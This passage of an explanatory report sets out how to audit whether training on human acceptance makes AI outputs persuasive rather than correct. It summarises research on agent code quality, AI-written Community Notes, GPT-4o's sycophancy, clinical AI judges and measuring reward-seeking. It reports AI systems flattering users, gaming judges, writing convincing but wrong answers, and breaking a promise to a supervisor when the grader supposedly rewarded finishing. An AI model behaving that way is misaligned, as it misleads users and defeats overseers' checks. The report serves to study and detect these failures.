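*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for about a year. Developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones overall, but they made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, to the agents' lines at a 46% higher rate. The agents' changes also introduced more security weaknesses.

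The extra maintenance was greater in projects that merged a larger share of their changes without review. Each additional 10 percentage points was associated with roughly 6% more maintenance of agent code relative to human code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. If nobody read a change before merging it, its explanation can't have persuaded anyone, so some faulty code probably gets in because nobody checks it.

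*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) used automated code checkers instead of waiting for fixes. Developers merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests, and many of the merged ones introduced new warnings, often while removing old ones. Automated checks work equally well on rejected requests, but many warnings concern style, and code with no warnings can still do the wrong thing.

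Other studies measure how long code lasts before anyone changes it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared merged requests by agents and people in 215 repositories. When every request counted equally, agent-written lines were 17% less likely than human-written ones to be changed at any given time. When every line counted equally, the difference could have been due to chance.

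They explain why weighting matters with a made-up repository of 100 human pull requests. One request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. Developers modified 91% of the human code if each line counts equally, but 1% if each request does. A modification also doesn't imply a defect, since developers change working code to add features.

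In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers analysed their data in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that code from the autonomous agent Devin was modified sooner than human code. But lines in one repository often change together, and when the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 showed a difference, as many as with randomly shuffled labels. They also applied the methods of five published studies to their own data, and could change each result by altering a single choice. For example, Xia and Miller's finding of more corrective maintenance depended on the method used to identify corrections.

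The evidence therefore suggests that agents' merged code needs more repairs than people's, but the result depends on the method. Most of these studies also leave out rejected requests, so they can't be used to measure an acceptance gap. And they compare agents with people, whereas testing the effect of training a model on acceptance would require comparing checkpoints of that model from before and after the training.

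### Notes that raters call helpful

On the social network X, volunteers write short corrections called Community Notes under posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula behind this, which in words is

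predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm fits these quantities to all the ratings and uses the note's score to decide whether to show it. If only one political side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its good ratings and the score stays low. The generosity term similarly corrects for lenient raters. But a false note that convinces both sides still gets a high score.

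Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose letting language models write notes while people continue to rate them. They also propose using the ratings for training. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, and the note's expected score would be the reward. The language models would then be trained to get high predicted ratings from a model of people, like the chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings.

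They warn that their own proposal could lead to "helpfulness hacking", where a model trained to maximise the score might become very good at writing notes that sound neutral and persuasive but are inaccurate. More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. As a possible safeguard, they suggest having one AI criticise each note and another defend it, to help raters spot problems.

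AI writers have contributed notes since September 2025. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank, analysed the first seven months:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Rated helpful and shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Needing more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| No status yet | 8.2% | 7.4% |
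| Helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

X hasn't disclosed which models the AI accounts use, and the study couldn't establish how their developers trained them. The figures therefore don't test the proposal to train on ratings.

X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. More than half of this difference comes from AI notes reaching a verdict more often (20.3% of them did, compared with 13.1% of human notes). If AI notes had reached a verdict only as often as human notes, X would have shown 11.6% of them.

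Some notes are undecided because too few people rated them, and others because the algorithm holds back notes whose support comes mainly from one political side. Purnell counts 7,040 of the 22,499 undecided AI notes as under-reviewed, which leaves about 15,500 that this filter blocked. The 88.8% success rate covers only notes that attracted enough raters and got past the filter.

AI and human notes differed much less in their individual ratings than in the share shown. Raters called AI notes helpful in 66.0% of ratings and human notes in 62.8%. Because X shows only notes above a threshold, a small difference in ratings can greatly change how many notes appear.

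None of these figures measures accuracy, because Purnell didn't check the notes' claims independently. Raters who marked a note unhelpful could give reasons, and they chose "incorrect" in 31.9% of such ratings for AI notes and 31.6% for human notes, but this is also only their opinion. They rejected some accurate AI notes as unnecessary, such as one that explained the origin of a meme character under a joke post. They could also rate a false note helpful if they believed it.

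The higher rate isn't evidence of persuasion either. The AI notes may simply have been right more often. They also differed from human notes in several other ways:

- **Sources.** Every AI note cited at least one link, compared with 87.8% of human notes.
- **Length.** The median AI note had 363 characters, and the median human note had 245.
- **Choice of posts.** AI writers labelled 39.4% of the posts they corrected as manipulated media, while human writers did so for 13.3%.
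- **Tone.** Raters who disliked a note called it argumentative or biased less often if an AI had written it.

Links can help raters confirm a true claim or make a false one look well supported. AI notes did better in every broad topic, so the choice of topic doesn't explain the whole difference. But within a topic, AI writers may have picked posts that were easier to correct. To isolate persuasion, researchers would have to compare different presentations of the same claim under the same post.

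Some of the AI notes were wrong. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s investigation, *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), describes a video of a large protest in Boston in October 2025. A bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the most active note writers, proposed a note dating the video to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots of the draft spread, and a US senator repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Another bot wrote about an event in September 2025 as if Donald Trump were no longer president, and raters rejected that note.

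These examples show that raters catch some errors, but not how often, because the journalists didn't check a random sample of notes. The more serious mistakes would be among the notes that raters approved.

CJR also found that, among notes with a rating, raters judged AI and human notes helpful about equally often, whereas Purnell found a gap of about 20 points among notes with a verdict. CJR looked at eight AI accounts over about two months, and Purnell at 24 accounts over seven months. But Purnell reports an advantage for AI notes in every month, so the longer period doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The two analyses may have counted different notes as rated.

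### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of users approving of a deployed model while its behaviour got worse. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was too flattering and agreeable, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

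OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its second post, on 2 May, OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes, including a reward based on users' ratings and better use of the model's memory of past chats, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

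Before release, the company had run several kinds of test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations, including mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy before release | None |

The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would do well in such a trial whether or not its answers had improved. The experts' doubts depended less on the reward, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

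Good results on mathematics and coding tests don't rule out sycophancy either, because these tests, like those given to the therapy chatbot, may not include the prompts that trigger it.

The case shows that a company can miss a serious change in behaviour when its tests share a signal with its training. It doesn't give the size of an acceptance gap, because OpenAI published neither the approval rates nor the accuracy of the answers. It also can't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without it. OpenAI called its account an early assessment.

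A thumbs-up doesn't mean the user was persuaded. Someone might give one to a compliment they don't believe, or to a sympathetic answer that contains no factual claim. An auditor interested in persuasion would have to ask users whether they believed a specific claim, then check whether it was true.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and be ready to block a release over qualitative concerns even if user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ratings collected later could be more informative, as they were with the shopping assistants, but many people never learn whether the advice they got was good.

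### AI judges of clinical text

Hospitals increasingly use language models to write notes about patients' visits. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, far more than clinicians could review separately. Developers therefore have other models grade the notes against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) argues that a grading model stops being just a measuring instrument once developers use its scores to choose or train a model.

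One example is a note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric doesn't mention follow-up instructions, the judge may pass the note. If the developers then use the judge's scores to choose the note-writing model's prompt, such omissions could become more common.

Unlike the companies that collect users' ratings, some researchers have compared these judges' verdicts with separate ratings by physicians. In one study of a system that supports decisions about children's care, the judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, which is the false acceptance rate for unsafe answers if the physicians were right. The same judges had agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale, so agreement on one kind of question didn't guarantee that they would catch unsafe answers on another.

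A high overall agreement rate can also hide missed errors when errors are rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which 5 of 100 notes are unsafe. A judge that passes every note agrees with clinicians on 95 of them but misses all 5 unsafe ones. A judge that catches all 5 and wrongly flags 5 safe notes has the same 95% agreement.

Across eight designs, these judges did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, though they were good at noticing added or altered facts. Telling a judge to check for completeness wasn't enough; its performance partly recovered only when the procedure checked each fact in the transcript against the note.

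Two of the reviewed training studies used such scores as the reward. In one, judges that used a rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without one rated its answers lower for factual correctness. In the other, the reward added up points for separate items, so the model could delay the most urgent instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's by physicians' criteria that it hadn't trained on.

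In both examples, scores rise while quality falls, but both come from experiments that did not measure harm to patients. They also involve models persuading other models. A judge that ignores a missing instruction may have no relevant criterion or may fail to apply one, and in either case the writer doesn't need a convincing argument.

The choice of judge can affect how large an improvement appears. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge and by 13.1 points according to a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model that used it, and the safety score did not reflect this loss.

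Abou Mrad and colleagues found no study that trained one model on judges' labels and another on clinicians' labels, then tested both prospectively on independent clinical measures. They recommend comparing each new version with the old one on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which version they are rating or the judge's score. Physicians' ratings can also be wrong, but the model hasn't been trained against these physicians' verdicts.

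### What observation can show without outcomes

Acceptance records can still reveal confirmers' mistakes if two confirmers judge the same outputs. Suppose each output is either right or wrong, and the confirmers disagree on 20% of them. One confirmer must be wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates add up to at least 20%, and at least one of them misjudges 10% or more of the outputs.

In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, replacing an expert panel with an AI judge changed which of two clinical texts was preferred in 41.7% of comparisons. If one text in each pair was really better, then at least one of them, the judge or the panel, chose the worse text in at least 20.9% of pairs. We can't tell from this figure which was less reliable. Both could also have been wrong on pairs where they agreed.

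People also change their minds about outputs they have accepted. Suppose programmers accept 30 of every 100 suggestions from an earlier checkpoint and delete 3 of them within a day, then accept 38 of every 100 from a later checkpoint and delete 9 within a day. Acceptances rise by 8, but the number of suggestions kept for at least a day rises by only 2. That would be a good reason to check whether the later model's code looks better than it is, although programmers might also have deleted some of it because their plans changed.

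If deletions had stayed at 3, the company would have learned much less. The eight extra suggestions might be correct, or they might contain faults that nobody had found yet. The harder a fault is to notice, the longer the wrong suggestion is likely to remain. So although a rise in reversals can be a sign of a problem, a low rate doesn't rule one out.

Observation can also show which users, topics or versions account for a rise in acceptance, and therefore where to investigate first. To find out whether accuracy also rose, someone has to check whether a sample of the outputs is correct. The sample has to include rejected outputs, because accepted outputs alone would give a biased estimate.

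## Designing an audit that isolates persuasion

Suppose clinicians accept 40% of the wrong calls from an early checkpoint of the lesion model and 60% of those from a later one. The cause could be more persuasive reasons from the model, more lenient clinicians, mistakes that are harder to spot, or unreliable biopsy readings. An auditor can separate these explanations by varying one factor at a time, mostly by randomizing what each clinician sees. Archived cases suit this best, because a mistaken verdict can't harm a patient.

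### The lesions and the clinicians

The auditor first collects lesions with biopsy results and runs both checkpoints on all of them, with the same settings for generating answers. Because both are tested on the same lesions, differences in patient mix can't explain a change in accuracy or in F.

The lesions also have to be new to the model. In the mathematics experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one run rewarded a Gemini model for correct answers and another rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its solutions. In both runs, the model earned more reward on the training problems than on new ones, but the difference was much larger in the run that rewarded correct answers. Comparing the two trained models on the training problems would therefore have overstated the performance of both, especially the one rewarded for correct answers.

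Developers shouldn't train on the audit's outcomes or use them to choose between checkpoints. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 60 tasks for each application their computer-use agent had to operate, and set 20 of them aside for measuring the evaluator's error rates. The agent never trained on the true outcomes of those tasks. Choosing between checkpoints biases the audit even without any training. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 500 lesions and keeps the best scorer. If each checkpoint's true accuracy is 75% and their mistakes are unrelated, the chosen checkpoint's measured accuracy will be about 3 points too high on average, and the acceptance gap will look about 3 points smaller than it is.

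The same clinicians judge both checkpoints' calls, in random order and over the same weeks, without knowing which checkpoint made which call. If they get tired or come to trust the model more, that should affect their verdicts on both checkpoints about equally. No clinician judges the same lesion twice, since they might remember it.

Mixing older and newer calls also helps to show why checking becomes careless. The weaker model that judged the Gemini model's solutions stayed the same throughout training, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so the solutions it was reading must have caused the change. If a hospital's clinicians spent less time on each call every month, the hospital might blame their workload when the model's newer reasons had made checking seem unnecessary. On a mixed panel, tired clinicians would check all the calls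 less carefully, so if they neglect only the newer ones, the cause is something about those calls.

The panel should include some clinicians whose verdicts were not used in training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics, using a language model's judgments as the reward. The trained models' wrong answers also convinced judges from other model families, and a strict panel drawn from three families accepted 55% of them. If the later lesion model persuades only the clinicians who helped to train it, it has probably learned their particular weaknesses, but if it also persuades the other clinicians, patients elsewhere are at risk too.

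### Changing what clinicians see

The central experiment uses wrong calls that both checkpoints share. The auditor takes lesions that both checkpoints wrongly called benign and randomly assigns each clinician one of four versions of each case. The results here are illustrative:

| What the clinician sees | Share who judge the lesion benign |
|---|---|
| The photograph alone | 25% |
| The photograph and the call | 38% |
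| The photograph, the call and the earlier checkpoint's reason | 42% |
| The photograph, the call and the later checkpoint's reason | 56% |

The clinicians who see only the photograph form the blind arm. A quarter of them make the mistake, so the model didn't cause that share of the errors. Showing the model's call without a reason adds 13 points, through the anchoring and effort-saving that the annotation experiments measured. The last two rows have the same lesions and the same wrong call, and differ only in the reason given. The 14-point difference between them is therefore a persuasion effect, caused by how the reasons changed between the two checkpoints.

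Swapping the reasons works only where the checkpoints agree. For the other lesions, the auditor can use the blind arm to check whether the later checkpoint's mistakes are harder to avoid. Suppose F rises from 40% to 60%, while the share of clinicians who make the model's mistakes unaided rises from 25% to 45%. The model adds 15 points both times, so the whole rise could come from mistakes that people tend to make anyway. If the unaided share had stayed at 25%, the model's contribution would have grown from 15 points to 35.

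The diagnoses that checkpoints reach on their own provide better evidence than assigned ones, because a model may argue differently for a diagnosis it was told to defend. However, the auditor could get more cases with a shared diagnosis by telling both checkpoints to argue for the same one.

Correct calls need the same four versions. If the later reasons raise acceptance of correct calls but not of wrong ones, they are helping clinicians tell the two apart. If acceptance of both rises by 14 points, the reasons have become more convincing regardless of whether the call is right. Length may explain some of the increase, which the auditor can test with a fifth version that trims the later reason to the length of the earlier one.

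With code, the answer is harder to separate from its presentation. An auditor can rewrite a faulty program so that it behaves identically but has clear names and short helper functions, then randomly assign reviewers to the original or the rewritten version. If reviewers find the fault more often in the rewritten version, the original's tangled layout helped hide it. Wen and colleagues observed more tangled programs after RLHF, and this comparison would show how much the layout itself contributed to false acceptance.

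### Planted mistakes

An audit of a deployed model may continue for years, and clinicians who kept judging the first checkpoint's calls would start to recognise them. The auditor can instead prepare a large pool of wrong outputs and mix a random selection into each round, so that no clinician sees the same one twice. The pool doesn't change, so if clinicians start accepting more of these outputs, they have become more lenient. If acceptance of the wrong outputs rises by 10 points while F rises by 20, leniency probably explains about half of the rise in F.

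However, the model may have caused the leniency. A clinician who has spent a year reading its convincing reasons may now trust any output that looks like its work, including a planted one. The auditor can check this by giving the planted mistakes to clinicians who don't use the model at work. If only the model's regular users become more lenient, their experience with it is a likely cause.

Planted mistakes have to be plausible, because clinicians will catch obvious ones however lenient they are. One way to produce plausible mistakes is to train a model to make them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model to play two roles on school mathematics problems. In one role it was rewarded for correct solutions that a smaller model rated as convincing, and in the other for convincing but wrong ones. Over successive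 rounds, the wrong solutions went from having several obvious errors to having a single subtle one. People checking them under time pressure also caught fewer, although that result comes from a pilot with design flaws.

Too many planted mistakes would change the clinicians' behaviour. If the model is wrong 25% of the time and planted outputs raise this to 50%, clinicians may notice and become warier, which would lower F. The share of planted outputs should be small and the same in every round.

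### Resolving a sample of live calls

An archive of biopsied lesions can show what persuades clinicians, but not how often they accept wrong calls in daily work, because it contains only lesions that somebody thought worth a biopsy. To measure F in practice, the auditor has to check whether a sample of the deployed model's calls were correct. If a call's chance of being sampled depends on the verdict, and the auditor ignores this, the measured rates will have verification bias.

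Suppose the model makes 10,000 calls, of which clinicians accept 8,000 and reject 2,000. The auditor resolves 400 of each, chosen at random.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Resolved | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Found to be wrong | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Calls that each resolved one represents | 20 | 5 | |
| Estimated wrong calls | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

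Of the 800 resolved calls, 300 are wrong, and clinicians accepted 100 of those, which suggests an accuracy of 62.5% and an F of 33%. But each resolved acceptance represents 20 calls and each resolved rejection only 5. With those weights, 3,000 of the 10,000 calls are wrong, so accuracy is 70%, and clinicians accepted 2,000 of the 3,000, so F is 67%. Without the weights, clinicians appear to catch two thirds of the wrong calls, when they actually catch one third.

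If the auditor had resolved only accepted calls, accuracy would have appeared to be 75%. The auditor couldn't have estimated F, because the sample would have contained no wrong calls that clinicians had rejected.

Sampling the rejections more heavily still helps, as long as the auditor applies the weights. In this example, the 95% interval for F runs from about 62% to 71%. With a simple random sample, the auditor would have to resolve about 1,500 calls instead of 800 to be as precise. Wen and colleagues sampled unevenly for a similar reason. They took 200 of their 250 questions from those on which both versions of the model were right or both were wrong, and 50 from the rest, then reweighted the verdicts to estimate acceptance and error rates for all questions.

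The general rule is inverse probability weighting, a standard method in statistics:

estimate = sum of (score ÷ chance of being resolved) / sum of (1 ÷ chance of being resolved)

For accuracy, the score is 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. For F, the sums cover only the wrong calls, and the score is 1 if a clinician accepted the call.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) tested this rule on simulated data from a model that found 75% of positive cases. The model appeared to find only 63% when difficult cases were more likely to have known outcomes, and 85% when easy cases were. Weighting brought both figures back to 75%, but 95% of the weighted estimates fell between 72% and 79%, a wider range than the 74% to 77% obtained when every outcome was known.

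Weighting can't correct for calls that had no chance of being resolved. If every accepted call of "benign" leads to a discharge and nobody examines those patients again, the data contain no information about any melanomas among them. Taking biopsies from a random sample of harmless-looking moles would be hard to justify, but the hospital could recall a random sample of discharged patients for a second examination by dermatologists who haven't seen the model's call or the first clinician's verdict. This would miss some early melanomas, but it is much better than assuming there were none.

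### How many wrong outputs the audit needs

F depends only on wrong outputs, so their number determines how small a change the auditor can detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the given size), each checkpoint needs about

n = 7.85 × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / (F₂ − F₁)²

wrong outputs, where F₁ and F₂ are the earlier and later rates.

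| Rise in F | Wrong outputs per checkpoint | Resolved outputs per checkpoint, if one in five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 45% | 1,531 | about 7,700 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | about 1,900 |
| 40% to 60% | 95 | about 480 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many resolved outputs. An accurate predictor is also harder to audit. If only one output in twenty is wrong, detecting a 10-point rise takes about 7,700 resolved outputs per checkpoint. The experiment with swapped reasons needs much less data. The biopsies already exist, so the auditor can pick out the wrong calls before recruiting anyone, and about 200 verdicts on each version would be enough to detect the 14-point difference in the example.

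The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. If ten clinicians judge each of 40 lesions, their 400 verdicts contain less information than verdicts on 400 different lesions, because clinicians tend to be wrong about the same lesions. With a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts on the same lesion, the 400 verdicts contain about as much information as 143 independent ones. Giving each clinician different lesions is usually a better use of their time.

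### Outcomes that the prediction can change

In intensive care, accepting a prediction of death can lead to the patient's death, which makes the prediction look correct. The auditor can avoid this by recording the model's prediction for a random fraction of patients without showing it to the treating clinicians. These patients' outcomes show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its predictions.

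Corbin and colleagues propose randomly withholding a model's advice to address a related problem. Their models predict the results of common laboratory tests and advise clinicians not to order a test when its result is easy to predict. If clinicians follow the advice, only the tests with unpredictable results go ahead, so a successful model appears to be getting worse. In their simulations, a model's AUC appeared up to 20% lower than its true value, which might lead a hospital to switch off a useful system. They suggest withholding the advice in, say, 5% of the cases that would trigger it. Those tests go ahead as usual, and each counts 20 times in the analysis. This brought the estimates back to the true values.

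They considered estimating how often clinicians follow the advice and weighting by that estimate instead. But clinicians may decide partly on things the medical record doesn't contain, such as how ill a patient looks, so the weights would probably be wrong. Random withholding avoids this problem because the hospital sets the probability of withholding advice.

Clinicians give no verdict on a withheld prediction, because they never see it. To measure F as well as accuracy, the auditor can later show these predictions to a panel of clinicians who didn't treat the patients, along with the records available when the predictions were made. The panel's verdicts can't affect the outcomes, but its members can't examine the patients, so their F may differ from that of the treating clinicians.

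Withholding predictions is harder to defend when a prediction might save a life. The hospital could withhold them only in cases where doctors disagree about whether the model helps, and stop withholding them if patients without predictions do worse.

### Slow and ambiguous outcomes

Many outcomes become known after the developers have replaced the checkpoint. Auditors can measure persuasion sooner by using an archive of resolved cases while the live sample continues. The live sample needs the same follow-up period for every checkpoint. If a company compares code that users accepted a year ago with code they accepted last month, the newer code will seem to have fewer faults because people have had less time to find them.

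Ambiguous outcomes can make F rise even if confirmers' behavior doesn't change. Suppose clinicians accept 40% of clearly wrong calls and 60% of doubtful ones, and the auditor counts both as wrong. If doubtful calls make up a quarter of this combined group at the earlier checkpoint and half at the later one, F rises from 45% to 50%. The auditor should publish three sets of results, with the doubtful cases left out, counted as correct, and counted as wrong. A conclusion that holds in all three is much safer than one that depends on the choice, as the sign of the gap did in the knee study.

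Errors in the reference standard can produce a similar rise. Suppose pathologists mistakenly mark 5% of the model's correct calls as wrong but never mark a wrong call as correct, and clinicians always accept 85% of correct calls and 40% of wrong ones. When the model is 80% accurate, the measured F is 47.5% rather than 40%, because some of the calls marked wrong are correct ones that clinicians rightly accepted. If the model's accuracy improves to 90%, these mislabeled calls make up a larger share of the calls marked wrong, and the measured F rises to 54%, even though clinicians are no more likely to accept a wrong call than before.

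A second pathologist can measure this by rereading a random sample of the slides without seeing the first reading. The sample has to include both calls that clinicians accepted and calls they rejected. If the auditor requested second readings only for accepted calls that seemed wrong, those readings would correct the errors that raise F and leave the ones that lower it.

### Training two copies from one checkpoint

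Swapping the reasons can show that the later checkpoint persuades more people, but not that the acceptance-based reward caused this. The later checkpoint has also had more training of every other kind. The strongest test of cause is to run the training again with a different reward:

1. Make two copies of one checkpoint.
2. Train both on the same items, with the same algorithm and for the same number of steps. Reward one for accepted outputs and the other for correct ones.
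3. Have the same panel judge both copies and the original checkpoint on new items, without knowing which model produced which output.
4. Compare their false acceptance rates, both overall and on the items that all three models got wrong.

The audit includes the original checkpoint because a difference between the two copies has two possible explanations. Suppose F is 60% for the copy trained on acceptance and 40% for the copy trained on outcomes. If F was 40% at the start, training on acceptance raised it. If F was 60% at the start, training on outcomes lowered it and training on acceptance didn't change it.

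Training on outcomes can also make mistakes harder to catch. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately and more slowly than the original model's solutions. If F rises equally in both copies, the rise isn't specific to the acceptance-based reward.

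The copy trained on outcomes will usually be more accurate, and its remaining mistakes may be harder ones. This could raise its F and hide the effect of the other copy's reward, so the comparison on shared mistakes matters. The auditor should also repeat the training several times with different random starting conditions, because ten thousand verdicts on one pair of copies would compare those two models precisely but would still compare the two rewards only once.

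Several studies have done parts of this test:

| Study | How the models were trained | Who judged the outputs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | On a stand-in for human verdicts, or on correctness | People | Actual human verdicts as the reward, and enough text for the reading model |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | On a weaker model's acceptance, or on correctness | The same weaker model | Human judges, and an F for each copy |
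| Zhou | On a language model's acceptance, or on a modified version of its judgment | Language models | Human judges, and a copy trained on outcomes |
| Liang and colleagues | On ratings given before or after the rater learned how a simulated purchase turned out | People | A copy trained on outcomes alone, and an F for each copy |

Of the studies with human judges, Wen and colleagues' came closest to isolating persuasion. False acceptance rose much less after training on correctness, which is good evidence that the reward mattered. But because the passages were shortened, the reading model often couldn't have found the right answer under either reward.

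The Gemini experiment has the cleaner training comparison, because both runs started from the same model and the run that rewarded acceptance never used the correct answers. On new problems, accuracy peaked at 77.3% when training rewarded correctness and 72.6% when it rewarded acceptance. In the acceptance run, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. However, some of what the model learned would probably not work on people. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments written as if the judge had already spoken.

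Zhou gives enough figures to set limits on F. During training, the judge's acceptance rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, F must have been at least 65% at the start and 92.5% at the end. F can't have been above 90% at the start, because that would require more acceptances than the judge gave. F therefore rose, though the exact increase can't be calculated from these limits alone. In another run, a reward designed to stop the judge from anchoring on the answer in front of it kept false acceptances at zero throughout.

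Nobody appears to have published the complete test, which would train one copy of the predictor on people's verdicts and another on resolved outcomes, then measure the human false acceptance rate for both copies and the original. Cost is probably one reason, because the copy trained on acceptance needs fresh human verdicts throughout training, in addition to the panel's verdicts at the end.

### A test on the model itself

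These comparisons all measure how people respond to the model. Researchers can also test whether the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores its outputs during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

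The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the opposite. None of the documents described how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate.

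Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but needed that tool to finish. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points, so the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what the grader supposedly wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

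The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference, and the models inferred that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the set-up as a test and answer accordingly.

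The researchers had first run the experiment with harmless coding habits, such as single or double quotation marks, and with several pairs of parties. In those runs, later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and European law, while their preferences among those other three changed comparatively little. A general improvement in absorbing documents might have produced the late checkpoint's larger difference, but it wouldn't explain this pattern.

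The researchers also tried the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of an open model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Another version, which had learned to cheat on its programming tests, shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

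The o3 results come from one training run, and a negative result would be hard to interpret because the documents may not have changed the model's behavior. The grader in the documents was also an automated code grader. The experiment therefore shows that a model can become more responsive to its grader during training, but not that people accept more of its mistakes. A model can also become more persuasive without becoming more responsive to its grader, if training reinforces phrases that happened to get its outputs accepted.

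An auditor could adapt the test to a predictor built on a language model. The auditor would tell one copy of the predictor that the reviewing clinicians prefer confident reasons while the hospital wants doubts stated plainly, and tell the other copy the reverse. If the copies increasingly followed the clinicians' supposed preference at later checkpoints, that would be a good reason to run the more expensive test with two training rewards.

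### Matching results to explanations

The readings below assume that the panel judges all the checkpoints' outputs in random order, and that the auditor has weighted any uneven sample.

| Pattern of results | Reading |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and acceptance rise, and F stays level | The predictor has improved. |
| F rises, and acceptance of planted mistakes rises as much | Confirmers have become more lenient. Whether the predictor made them so is undecided unless people who don't use it also judge the planted mistakes. |
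| F rises, and people in the blind arm make the same mistakes more often by the same amount | The remaining mistakes are harder. |
| On the same wrong calls, people accept the later checkpoint's reasons more often, with no change for correct calls | The later reasons are more persuasive, and they make it harder to tell right from wrong. |
| The later reasons raise acceptance of wrong and correct calls equally | The later reasons are more persuasive whether or not the call is right. |
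| F rises even for calls without reasons, while the blind arm stays level and swapping reasons changes nothing | Undecided. Training may have favoured mistakes that people go along with once someone suggests them, or such mistakes may be what remains after the model stops making easier ones. |
| F rises as accuracy improves, but not after a second reading of the biopsies | Errors in the reference standard caused the apparent rise. |
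| Across several training runs, F rises in the copy trained on acceptance but not in the copy trained on outcomes | The acceptance-based reward caused the rise. |
| F rises equally in both copies | Something common to both kinds of training caused the rise, such as longer or less readable outputs. |
| F rises only in the copy trained on acceptance, but the copy trained on outcomes is no more accurate than the original | The reward made a difference, but it is undecided whether it would do so if the model could learn the task. The model may lack information, as it did with the shortened passages. |
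| F seems level, but its 95% interval includes a 10-point rise | Undecided, because the sample is too small. |
| The model increasingly follows its grader's supposed preferences, but F stays level | Training has made the model more responsive to its grader, but there is no sign yet that people accept more of its mistakes. |
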